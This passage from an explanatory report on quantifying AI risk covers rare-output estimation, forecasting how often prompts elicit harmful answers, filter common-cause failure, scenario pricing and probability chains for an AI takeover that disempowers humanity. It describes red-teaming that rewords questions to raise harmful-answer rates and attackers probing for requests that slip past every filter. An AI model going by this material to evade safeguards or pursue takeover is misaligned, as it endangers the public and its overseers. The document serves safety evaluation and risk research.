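Importance sampling makes a rare output more common in testing, then corrects for the change. Suppose a certain phrase always triggers a dangerous answer and appears in one in a million ordinary prompts. A tester puts it in half of 1,000 test prompts and gets 500 dangerous answers. Because the phrase is 500,000 times more common in the test than in ordinary use, each dangerous answer counts as 1/500,000 of an answer. The estimate is 500/1,000 × 1/500,000, or one in a million, which matches the phrase's frequency in ordinary prompts.

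Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with methods that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They estimated how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice for what comes next, for each of three small models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of code. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be much use.

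Wu and Hilton's main activation method splits the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is reliable only if the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate in their experiments. They still see promise in activation methods because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the output, and activation methods don't. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to calculate by treating the output as random.

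Some methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero. The scoring rule Wu and Hilton used is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer testing a new system wouldn't know those probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that can handle zeros. Importance sampling frequently gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the older activation method gave estimates that were too high.

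Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The sampler discards the cases that fail each step and generates new ones from those that pass. Its estimates were less biased than those of the older activation method but more scattered from token to token. It often scored best when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the older method scored best when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty. A safety auditor who considers underestimates much worse may therefore reasonably prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate.

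All these tests used models with at most four layers and single-token outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which, like Wu and Hilton's work, came from the Alignment Research Center, shows that calculation can outperform sampling for some random, untrained networks.

### Forecasting failures at the scale of deployment

A company may test an AI system on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small test to predict how bad the worst prompt in a larger set would be. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that does not produce dangerous instructions when tried once may still produce them once in 10,000 attempts.

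Their method applies extreme value theory to these probabilities. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The method fits C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolates. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in n then reduces −ln Q by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third, the estimated probability of failure is 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably have seen no failures.

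Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than generating and judging many full answers.

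The method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to transformed probabilities. Jones and colleagues call their forecasts high-quality, and 72% of them fell within a factor of ten of the truth. But if the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one, which matters because underestimates give developers false confidence.

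The forecasts covered sets of prompts at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test set, so forecasting for billions of prompts is still an extrapolation. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

An estimate of how likely a model is to answer a question harmfully can be far too low for a reworded version of the same question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate this probability. They altered a model's activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and reweighted them to match the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original. They then had another AI system reword the questions without trying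 to trick the model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

The figure of one in 8 million is hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per question, which can only rule out probabilities above about three in 10,000 if none contains a harmful answer. They found that estimates from 30% of the reworded questions predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they divided the questions at random, so this result doesn't show whether the method works for new subjects or new kinds of attack.

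Evaluators can get more realistic prompts by reusing real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. According to the OpenAI team's summary, in a study of GPT-5.4 this method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common, counting only types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method is much less informative about rare behaviour, because a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations will probably not appear in any sample small enough for OpenAI to replay.

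*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rarer behaviour in systems whose internals the researchers can't see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method generates artificial prompts from random numbers and moves step by step towards more extreme responses, using as few as 200 runs. But the resulting probabilities apply to those artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in actual use. They also measured fairly mild behaviour, namely extremely long or repetitive answers that waste computing power.

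Developers might also make failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning AI agents so that an extreme value method can better predict their worst risk scores. If this works, it will improve forecasts for agents trained this way, but those forecasts are useful only if the risk scores track real harm.

### Why an output rate is not a rate of harm

Suppose an AI system gives usable attack instructions in response to one in 10,000 requests for them, and people make a million such requests in a year. The system will produce about 100 sets of instructions. If 1% of the people who receive them act on them, and 1% of those who act succeed, we should expect 0.01 successful attacks a year. If both figures are 10%, we should expect one attack a year. The output rate is the same in both cases, so we can't determine which pair of figures is right by testing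 the AI system.

Some harmful outputs also provide no uplift. One of the sentences measured by Jones and colleagues names two household products that produce chlorine gas when mixed. Manufacturers print similar warnings on bottles of bleach, so a model that repeats this does very little to help anyone cause harm. Conversely, a person might get a lot of help from a series of answers that each look harmless, and the measured rate would then be too low.

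The number of attempts per person also matters. If each attempt has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of success, someone who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting the instructions. Output rates are therefore best used as one input to a risk model, alongside separate estimates of how many people would misuse the system, how hard they would try and what the output would enable them to do.

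### Writing scenarios and pricing them

The methods described so far apply only to harms that someone has already identified. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main obstacle in assessing frontier AI. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has yet imagined. They also warn of the Lucretius problem, Taleb's term for the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

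Their proposal builds on an exercise in which the US government, under its terrorism insurance programme, already sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack and asks what they would have to pay. In one case, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The description specifies the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the area of contamination, and insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

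Carpenter and colleagues would extend this to AI and ask for probabilities as well as losses. An agency writes a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist using an AI system to develop a nerve agent for an attack on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the scenario is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result and repeats the process with a new scenario. Keeping the two groups independent should reduce the chance that people attached to a story also judge its plausibility.

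Working through a detailed scenario has advantages over asking a general question about AI catastrophe. People have to explain how each step would happen, and underwriters may find that a frightening story depends on something very unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the process to correct excessive pessimism as well as complacency. It can also add missing branches to an event tree.

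It is much less clear how to turn the scenarios into a total probability. Any story specified down to the date and subway line has a probability close to zero, so it has to stand for a wider group of similar attacks, and the estimate depends on how wide that group is. Each added detail can also make a story feel more believable even though it makes the story less probable.

The underwriters also can't tell how much of the total risk the scenarios cover. Suppose they assess 20 scenarios that don't overlap and give each a probability of one in 10,000 a year. Their combined probability is 0.2% a year. If those scenarios make up half of the total risk, the total is 0.4%, but if they make up only 1%, it is 20%. Writing more scenarios helps, but no one can know how many are still missing.

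Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model in which agencies record every imagined event in enough detail to value it and never forget one. The model can show why the process would help if the underwriters' estimates are informative, but not whether they are. Underwriters normally learn from claims, and there are no claims for an AI catastrophe, so their estimates depend on expert judgement.

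### Allowing for a flawed argument

An estimate from any of these methods is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is all that a risk model can provide. Suppose a model gives one in a billion, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is:

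- From the model being right: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001
- From the model being wrong: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

The total probability is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the model's figure, and 99.99% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Finding out whether the model is wrong would therefore change the total far more than refining the model until it gives one in a trillion, which would have almost no effect.

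A one-in-1,000 chance of serious error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals, and retractions miss many errors. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in a risk estimate's underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory, and in the calculations. American scientists understood the relevant physics before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.

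Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists estimated that the risk of it producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion a year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far without allowing for the anthropic shadow.

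One objection is that an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. It is harder to estimate P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, because many flawed arguments have true conclusions. For example, after correcting the flaw in the collider argument, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the risk was at most one in a trillion a year, which was even lower than the original bound. If the risk given a flaw in the model above were one in a million instead of 1%, the total would be two in a billion. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows P(X|not A) well, but they think people who set it very low should have to justify it.

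Some claims require extraordinary justification. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had worked on collider safety spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument for such a figure had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the figure could be right only if the risk were below 10⁻³⁷ even when the argument was flawed.

Independent arguments are a better way to reduce the total. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case used this approach for black holes, arguing separately that they would decay, that they couldn't behave as a dangerous black hole would need to, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. But as with redundant software, it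 is difficult to show that the arguments don't share a mistake.

AI risk models usually give much higher probabilities than one in a billion, so the correction can raise or lower them. The worm tree gives about 1% a year. If its author thinks there is a 50% chance that the tree is seriously wrong, and would then fall back on Laplace's rule, a ten-year record gives a corrected estimate of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8.3%, or about 4.7%. A 70-year record gives about 1.2%. The choice of reference class still changes the estimate by a factor of about four, even though the author may have built the tree to avoid that choice.

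## How risks add up over time and across hazards

The worm tree gives a probability for one kind of event in one year. Governments also need to know the risk over decades and from all hazards together, so modellers have to combine many estimates. To do this, they must assume something about how the events depend on one another, and that assumption sometimes changes the total more than the individual estimates do.

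### One hazard over many years

If an event has the same probability p every year, the chance of at least one event in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% a year, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63% over a century.

The formula assumes that the modeller knows p. Recall the modeller who was certain that $10 billion worms strike at a rate of 1% a year, and her colleague who thought rates of 0.1% and 1.9% equally likely. They agree about next year, but he expects a safer century than she does:

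- At 0.1% a year: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%
- At 1.9% a year: 1 − 0.981¹⁰⁰ = 85.3%
- Average of the two: 47.4%

If the annual rate is fixed but uncertain, the chance of at least one event is always lower than if the rate were known to equal its average. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% cuts the century's risk by 54 percentage points, while raising it from 1% to 1.9% adds only 22, because the event was already likely and its probability can't exceed 100%. Another way to see this is that the colleague learns from years without an event. After 50 such years he would put the annual risk at 0.6%, and after 100 at 0.35%, while she would still say 1%.

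Both modellers expect an average of one worm per century. The modeller who is unsure of the annual rate gives a higher probability both to a century with no worms and to a century with several, so his view isn't clearly more reassuring when the harm can recur. His lower figure for the chance of at least one worm also depends on the rate staying the same all century. If the rate were instead drawn at random each year, with equal odds of 0.1% and 1.9%, each year would carry an independent 1% risk, and the chance of at least one worm in the century would return to 63%.

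For AI, a constant rate is hard to believe. When the annual probability changes, the chance of at least one event is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When annual probabilities are small, the chance of at least one event over a period depends almost entirely on their sum. If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the sum never exceeds 15%, and the total risk stays below 14% however long people wait. If it starts at 1% and doubles every ten years, the total risk reaches 63% in 30 years, compared with 100 years at a constant 1%.

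The same long-range forecast can imply very different risks in the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven event by the end of 2050. If that risk is spread evenly from 2026, it is about 3.8% a year, and the chance of no such event in the first five years is 82%. If the risk instead starts at about 0.5% a year and doubles every five years, that chance is 97%. Having no major event through 2030 would therefore be slight evidence against the even version and almost none against the rising one. Forecasts would be easier to check if forecasters also gave probabilities for dates before 2050.

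### Several hazards in one period

The same formula applies to independent hazards, with one term for each hazard instead of each year. If three hazards have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2% over a decade, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 16.2%.

Even if nobody knows how the hazards depend on one another, the total probability has lower and upper limits. It must be at least 10%, the largest single probability, and at most 17%, the sum of the probabilities. It would be 10% if the rarer events happened only in decades when the most common one did, and 17% if no two events ever happened in the same decade. Assuming independence gives an answer close to the upper limit, so the simple formula introduces little error for a few unlikely hazards. The error can be much larger with ten hazards at 10% each, where the formula gives 65% and the limits are 10% and 100%.

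The chance that several events all happen depends strongly on whether they tend to occur together. If two events each have a probability of 1% and are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.01%. If they always occur together, it is 1%, a hundred times higher. This matters whenever harm requires several things to go wrong, such as when an attacker must complete every step of a plan or defeat every safeguard.

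### Attackers who pass every step

If attackers complete each of an attack's five steps 30% of the time and the steps are independent, about 0.24% of attacks (0.3⁵) succeed.

Now suppose that attackers differ in skill. A quarter of them pass each step with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1. The average for every step is still 30%, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But the share of attacks that succeed is

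0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵ = 14.8%

The attackers who get through the first step are mostly the skilled ones, so 70% of them pass the second step, 87% of the remainder pass the third, and about 90% pass each of the last two. The correct probability of passing all five steps is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.87 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 15%. This is about 60 times the estimate that assumed independence, even though every input to that estimate was right. An experiment that recruited new participants for each step would find a 30% pass rate every time and miss this dependence, whereas one that followed the same people from start to finish would reveal it.

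Parameters in AI risk models can also be correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that a language model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. They say that most current risk models still assume independent parameters, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

It also matters whether the variation is between attackers or between possible AI systems. Imagine 100 attackers who all rely on the same AI system. There is a 25% chance that the system gets them through each step 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that it gets them through only 10% of the time. Each attacker's chance of success is still 14.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is only about 25%. At least one success would be nearly certain if the variation came from the attackers' own skill, with a quarter of them at 90% per step and the rest at 10%. If the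 shared AI system turns out to be the more capable one, about 59 attackers succeed at once. The average number of successful attacks is the same in both cases, so a model that reports only this average can't show whether to expect some successful attacks regularly or a smaller chance of many at once.

### Safeguards that share a weakness

Common-cause failure is the same problem seen from the defender's side. Engineers often represent it with the beta-factor model, which divides a safeguard's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable all similar safeguards at once. The second kind makes up a share β of the total. If each of n safeguards fails with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

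βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

For example, a developer might use several filters that each miss 1% of dangerous requests:

| Number of filters | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Even with a β of 10%, the third filter barely lowers the failure rate, and adding more filters cannot bring it below βq, or one in 1,000. A developer who wants a lower rate has to reduce β, for instance by building the filters from different AI systems and training them on different data.

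Nuclear analysts estimate β from records of equipment failures. An AI developer could estimate it by collecting requests that get past one filter and measuring the fraction that also get past the others. This test would be useful and easy to run. But attackers deliberately look for requests that get past every filter, so β in a real attack may be well above the measured value.

### Copulas and the shortage of data

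Most inputs to a risk model are ranges instead of single numbers. A modeller who thinks that two inputs rise and fall together can represent this with a copula, a function that links separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. With the common Gaussian copula, a computer draws two random numbers from bell curves with a chosen correlation, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile from the corresponding input's distribution. Repeating this thousands of times approximates the joint distribution of the inputs.

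The modeller has to choose the type of copula as well as the strength of the link. For example, the two copulas below model the link between yearly losses from two kinds of AI-assisted attack. Under both, if we pick two years at random, the year with the larger loss from one kind of attack also has the larger loss from the other two-thirds of the time. But extreme losses are more strongly linked under the Gumbel copula.

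| Link between the losses | Both exceed their 1-in-100-year level | Both exceed their 1-in-1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |
| Gaussian copula | 13 in 10,000 years | 54 in 1 million years |
| Gumbel copula | 42 in 10,000 years | 410 in 1 million years |

The choice of copula changes the estimate by a factor of three at the 1-in-100-year level and nearly eight at the 1-in-1,000-year level. Under either copula, a century of records would probably contain no year in which both losses exceeded their 1-in-100-year levels, so we can't use those records to choose between them.

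Jackson and colleagues also point out that the number of links between inputs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Five parameters have ten pairwise correlations, and ten parameters have 45. A complete description of five steps that can each succeed or fail takes 31 numbers: five step probabilities, ten pairwise links, and 16 links among groups of three or more steps. For ten steps, it takes 1,023. Analysts rarely have data for any of the links, and Jackson and colleagues warn that adding them can bring in so much new uncertainty that it defeats the purpose.

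It is usually better to model the cause of the dependence. In the five-step attack, attacker skill accounts for all the correlations, so a modeller who includes skill needs only three numbers: the share of skilled attackers and the success rate of each group. A Bayesian network does this with arrows from causes such as skill to the steps they affect, and a table of probabilities for each variable given its causes. The tables can grow quickly, since a yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities. Touzet and colleagues recommend both copulas and Bayesian networks for AI risk, and note that published attempts to quantify that risk tend to overlook dependence altogether.

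### The dispute over long chains

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known quantitative argument about an AI takeover, a chain of six conditional probabilities. He multiplied them to get a risk of about 5% by 2070 and later raised his estimate to about 10%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) adapted the chain and used it to survey 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with human-level abilities in all areas.

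| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| AGI that shares human aims is much harder to build than AGI that doesn't but still looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic | 62.5% |
| It gains access to inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
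| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of all six | 18.7% |

Bates then examined the disagreement behind these averages by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplying the answers, and repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. Their geometric mean, which gives low values a lot of weight, was 1.6%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that most people overlook this because they expect high and low guesses to cancel out. They don't cancel out when multiplied, because one very low probability makes the whole product low and no other step can exceed 100% to make up for it.

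The ordinary average of Bates's 5,000 products, about 9.6%, is a better estimate of the probability of catastrophe than their geometric mean, 1.6%. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, for example, the overall chance of a catastrophe is the ordinary average, 5%, but the geometric mean is 0.3%. Bates concedes that the choice of average is debatable, and puts more weight on the spread of results, since a government might prepare differently for a 1% risk than for a 50% risk.

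The direction of the skew also depends on how the modeller describes the chain. If catastrophe requires four independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%, the average risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, and the median is 2.6%. If survival instead requires four things to go right, with the same uncertainty about each, the median chance of survival is 2.6%, so the median risk of catastrophe is 97.4%. Uncertainty about independent steps doesn't change the average of their product. It only makes the median differ from the average, so it can't by itself show that AI is safe.

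A more serious objection is that Bates's simulation mixes answers from different people. Suppose one respondent answers 20% to all six questions and another answers 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If we instead draw each answer at random from either person, the average product falls to 2.8%. The same problem arose in the five-step attack, where the shared factor was skill rather than optimism or pessimism. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Replying to critics, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers, and the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Most of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from the mixing, although the geometric mean was still low, at 2.3%.

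Some critics argue that breaking an outcome into a chain of many stages biases the estimate downwards, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People don't fully take in what it would mean for the earlier steps to have happened, so they give the later ones probabilities that are too low. For example, an analyst might use 30% for the second step of the attack when the right figure is 70%. People are also reluctant to say 98% when 90% sounds more modest, and over ten steps that difference lowers the combined probability from 82% to 35%. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Bates similarly notes that the chain considers only one AGI, when containing one may not mean containing the next. If ten systems each carried an independent 5% risk, the total risk would be 40%.

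Defenders of the method can reply that the multiplication is correct as long as the conditional probabilities are, and that a person who estimates the outcome directly makes the same judgements without stating them. A single overall guess is also open to the opposite bias, because a vivid story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. Bates also merged the six steps into four, which made extremely low products rarer but left the geometric mean largely unchanged.

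The survey offers some evidence of the size of the bias, because respondents also estimated the risk of catastrophe directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% for the product of the steps. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying the steps gave lower answers, as the critics would predict, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. However, people who answer both kinds of question in one survey may adjust one answer to fit the other, and neither estimate can be checked against an outcome. A stronger test would give the two formats to separate groups of forecasters, on questions that will soon resolve. Until someone does that for chains of this kind, leaving out other routes seems a bigger worry than multiplying the steps, because no adjustment to the listed steps can account for a missing route.

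### When one harm makes another more likely

So far the events have depended on each other because they share a cause. One event can also change the chance of another. Suppose that a major cyberattack on hospitals has a 10% probability over a decade, and that an engineered disease has a 1% chance of getting out of control if the hospitals are working and a 10% chance if they aren't. The overall chance of an uncontrolled outbreak is

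0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

If a team of biologists assumed that hospitals were working, they would estimate the risk at 1%. Their estimate would be correct under that assumption, and a separate team's estimate for cyberattacks might be correct too, but neither team would have counted the 0.9 percentage points that come from the interaction between the hazards.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that interactions like this could produce a catastrophe without any single overwhelming event. She contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, such as a takeover by an AI system far more capable than humans. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken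 the systems societies rely on, until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include AI-generated disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses from automation. Each weakens something that would help people cope with the others, such as trust in elections or the stability of markets.

Kasirzadeh's distinction affects what a risk model has to include. Toby Ord's 2020 book defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. An analyst who adopts that definition will list takeovers and engineered pandemics but treat disinformation as a separate, lesser problem. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation hides a causal link between disinformation and such catastrophes.

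She doesn't attach probabilities to her hypothesis, but a made-up example shows how much the risk could grow. Suppose that a severe shock hits in 5% of years, and that a healthy society fails to recover from one such shock in 1,000. The annual risk of collapse is then one in 20,000, or 0.15% over 30 years. If smaller disruptions double the chance of failing to recover every five years, the 30-year risk is 2.1%, which is 14 times as high. The annual risk rises 64-fold over that period, but the shocks become neither more frequent nor more severe, so an analyst who checked the model against a record of shocks would see no change.

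The final shock might also have nothing to do with AI. If a financial crisis or a natural pandemic brought down a society that AI had weakened, a database of AI incidents would not record the collapse, and analysts could reasonably disagree about how much of it to attribute to AI.

The main weakness of the accumulative hypothesis is that it is hard to refute. Kasirzadeh refers to critical thresholds that small harms may eventually cross, but leaves setting them to other work. Without a threshold, people can read a calm decade as either evidence of resilience or a slow build-up. Societies also learn from harm. A series of small cyberattacks may lead hospitals to keep better backups, which would lower the risk from later attacks. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to measure resilience directly, for example by recording how long hospitals take to recover from attacks of similar size,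 and say beforehand what trend would count against the hypothesis.

### Feedback between attack and defence

Attackers and defenders also affect each other repeatedly. Suppose the ransom from each successful attack pays for another 0.5 successful attacks on average. One initial success then leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two successful attacks. If the figure is 0.8, the total is five, and if it is 0.9, the total is ten. At 1 or above, the total keeps growing until something else stops it, such as better defences or a shortage of targets. A modest error in this number can therefore greatly change the forecast.

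Event trees can't represent such a loop because every branch leads forwards. In the worm tree, the number of attempts stays at two a year whether or not last year's attempts succeeded. Standard Bayesian networks have the same limitation because they are acyclic, so no path of arrows can lead from a variable back to itself. A modeller can draw an arrow from attacks to defensive spending or from defensive spending to attacks, but not both.

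One solution is to give each period its own variables, so that attacks in 2027 affect defences in 2028, which affect attacks in 2029. Another is agent-based modelling, which simulates many attackers and defenders responding to one another. Jackson and colleagues consider such extensions feasible but laborious, since the modeller has to estimate how quickly and how strongly each side reacts. The alternative is to use a static model and replace it often, but participants in their workshop doubted that the field has enough people and money to do even that.

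### Lower bounds and double counting

A risk model can include only some of the ways in which AI could cause harm. Workshop participants suggested to Jackson and colleagues that many current methods may therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. If two scenarios have probabilities of 1% and 0.8% and can't both happen, the total risk is at least 1.8%, whatever other scenarios the model omits.

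The sum of the scenario estimates is a lower bound on the total risk only if the individual estimates aren't too high. If the correct figures were 0.1% and 0.08%, the sum of 1.8% would be ten times the risk from those scenarios and might well exceed the total risk. Adding more scenarios would not help if the modellers overestimated them all in the same way. To get a real lower bound, modellers have to use a cautiously low figure for each scenario, whereas safety analysts normally use cautiously high ones.

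The sum can also be too high because the scenarios overlap. Suppose the 1% is the chance that a criminal group causes $10 billion of damage with an AI-written worm, and the 0.8% is the chance that an AI-assisted attack on hospitals does that much damage. A criminal group's worm that does $10 billion of damage to hospitals belongs to both scenarios, so the sum of 1.8% counts it twice. If the probability of such an attack is 0.5%, the chance of at least one of the two scenarios is 1 + 0.8 − 0.5, or 1.3%.

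Entries in lists of AI risks often overlap. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible and observed harms, contains many overlapping entries, so adding up a probability for each entry would not give a meaningful total. Checking 20 scenarios for overlap means comparing 190 pairs. It is easier to prevent overlap at the start by sorting scenarios by one feature that every event has exactly once, such as who began the attack. A modeller could use separate categories for states, criminal groups, lone individuals and AI systems acting without instructions, with a rule for joint operations.

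Whether a lower bound is useful depends on the decision. If a regulator's limit is a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, a sound lower bound of 1.3% shows that the risk is over the limit. If the limit is 2%, the same figure can't show that the risk is acceptable, because unmodelled scenarios could easily add 0.7 percentage points.

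## Expert estimates and how to test the experts

Most of the numbers in AI risk models come from expert judgement, because nobody has records of how often criminals succeed with AI systems that are a few months old or don't exist yet. Testing the experts therefore indirectly tests the risk model. To give good answers, the model needs both a sound structure and good numbers from the experts.

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is the best-known procedure for expert elicitation. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. The procedure makes experts explain their answers but doesn't check those answers against known facts.

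### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI, a nonprofit that builds AI risk models, uses a version of Delphi called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and makes an estimate alone. The group discusses these estimates, each expert privately makes a second one, and the organisers combine the second estimates.

For each question, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. People asked directly for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. Letting them choose the range first and then say how sure they are of it is meant to reduce this overconfidence.

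Suppose an expert's best guess for the success rate of an attack step is 30%, and she is 60% confident that the rate is between 20% and 50%. To compare her range with those of colleagues who chose other confidence levels, analysts can rescale every range to 90% confidence. A simple method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, which gives a range of 15% to 60%. SaferAI instead fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers.

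*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI and its collaborators applied IDEA to ransomware attacks on small businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The key risk indicators, meaning the measures of AI capability that the team linked to the risk model's parameters, were two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Experts estimated each parameter's value if a given benchmark task were the hardest that an AI system could solve. There were ten parameters and five tasks for each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

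The team had already estimated each parameter for attacks without AI, as a baseline. One expert gave a value three times lower than this baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for every task linked to one parameter, however hard the task. The simulation that combined the answers drew on each expert equally often, so these answers counted as much as the others.

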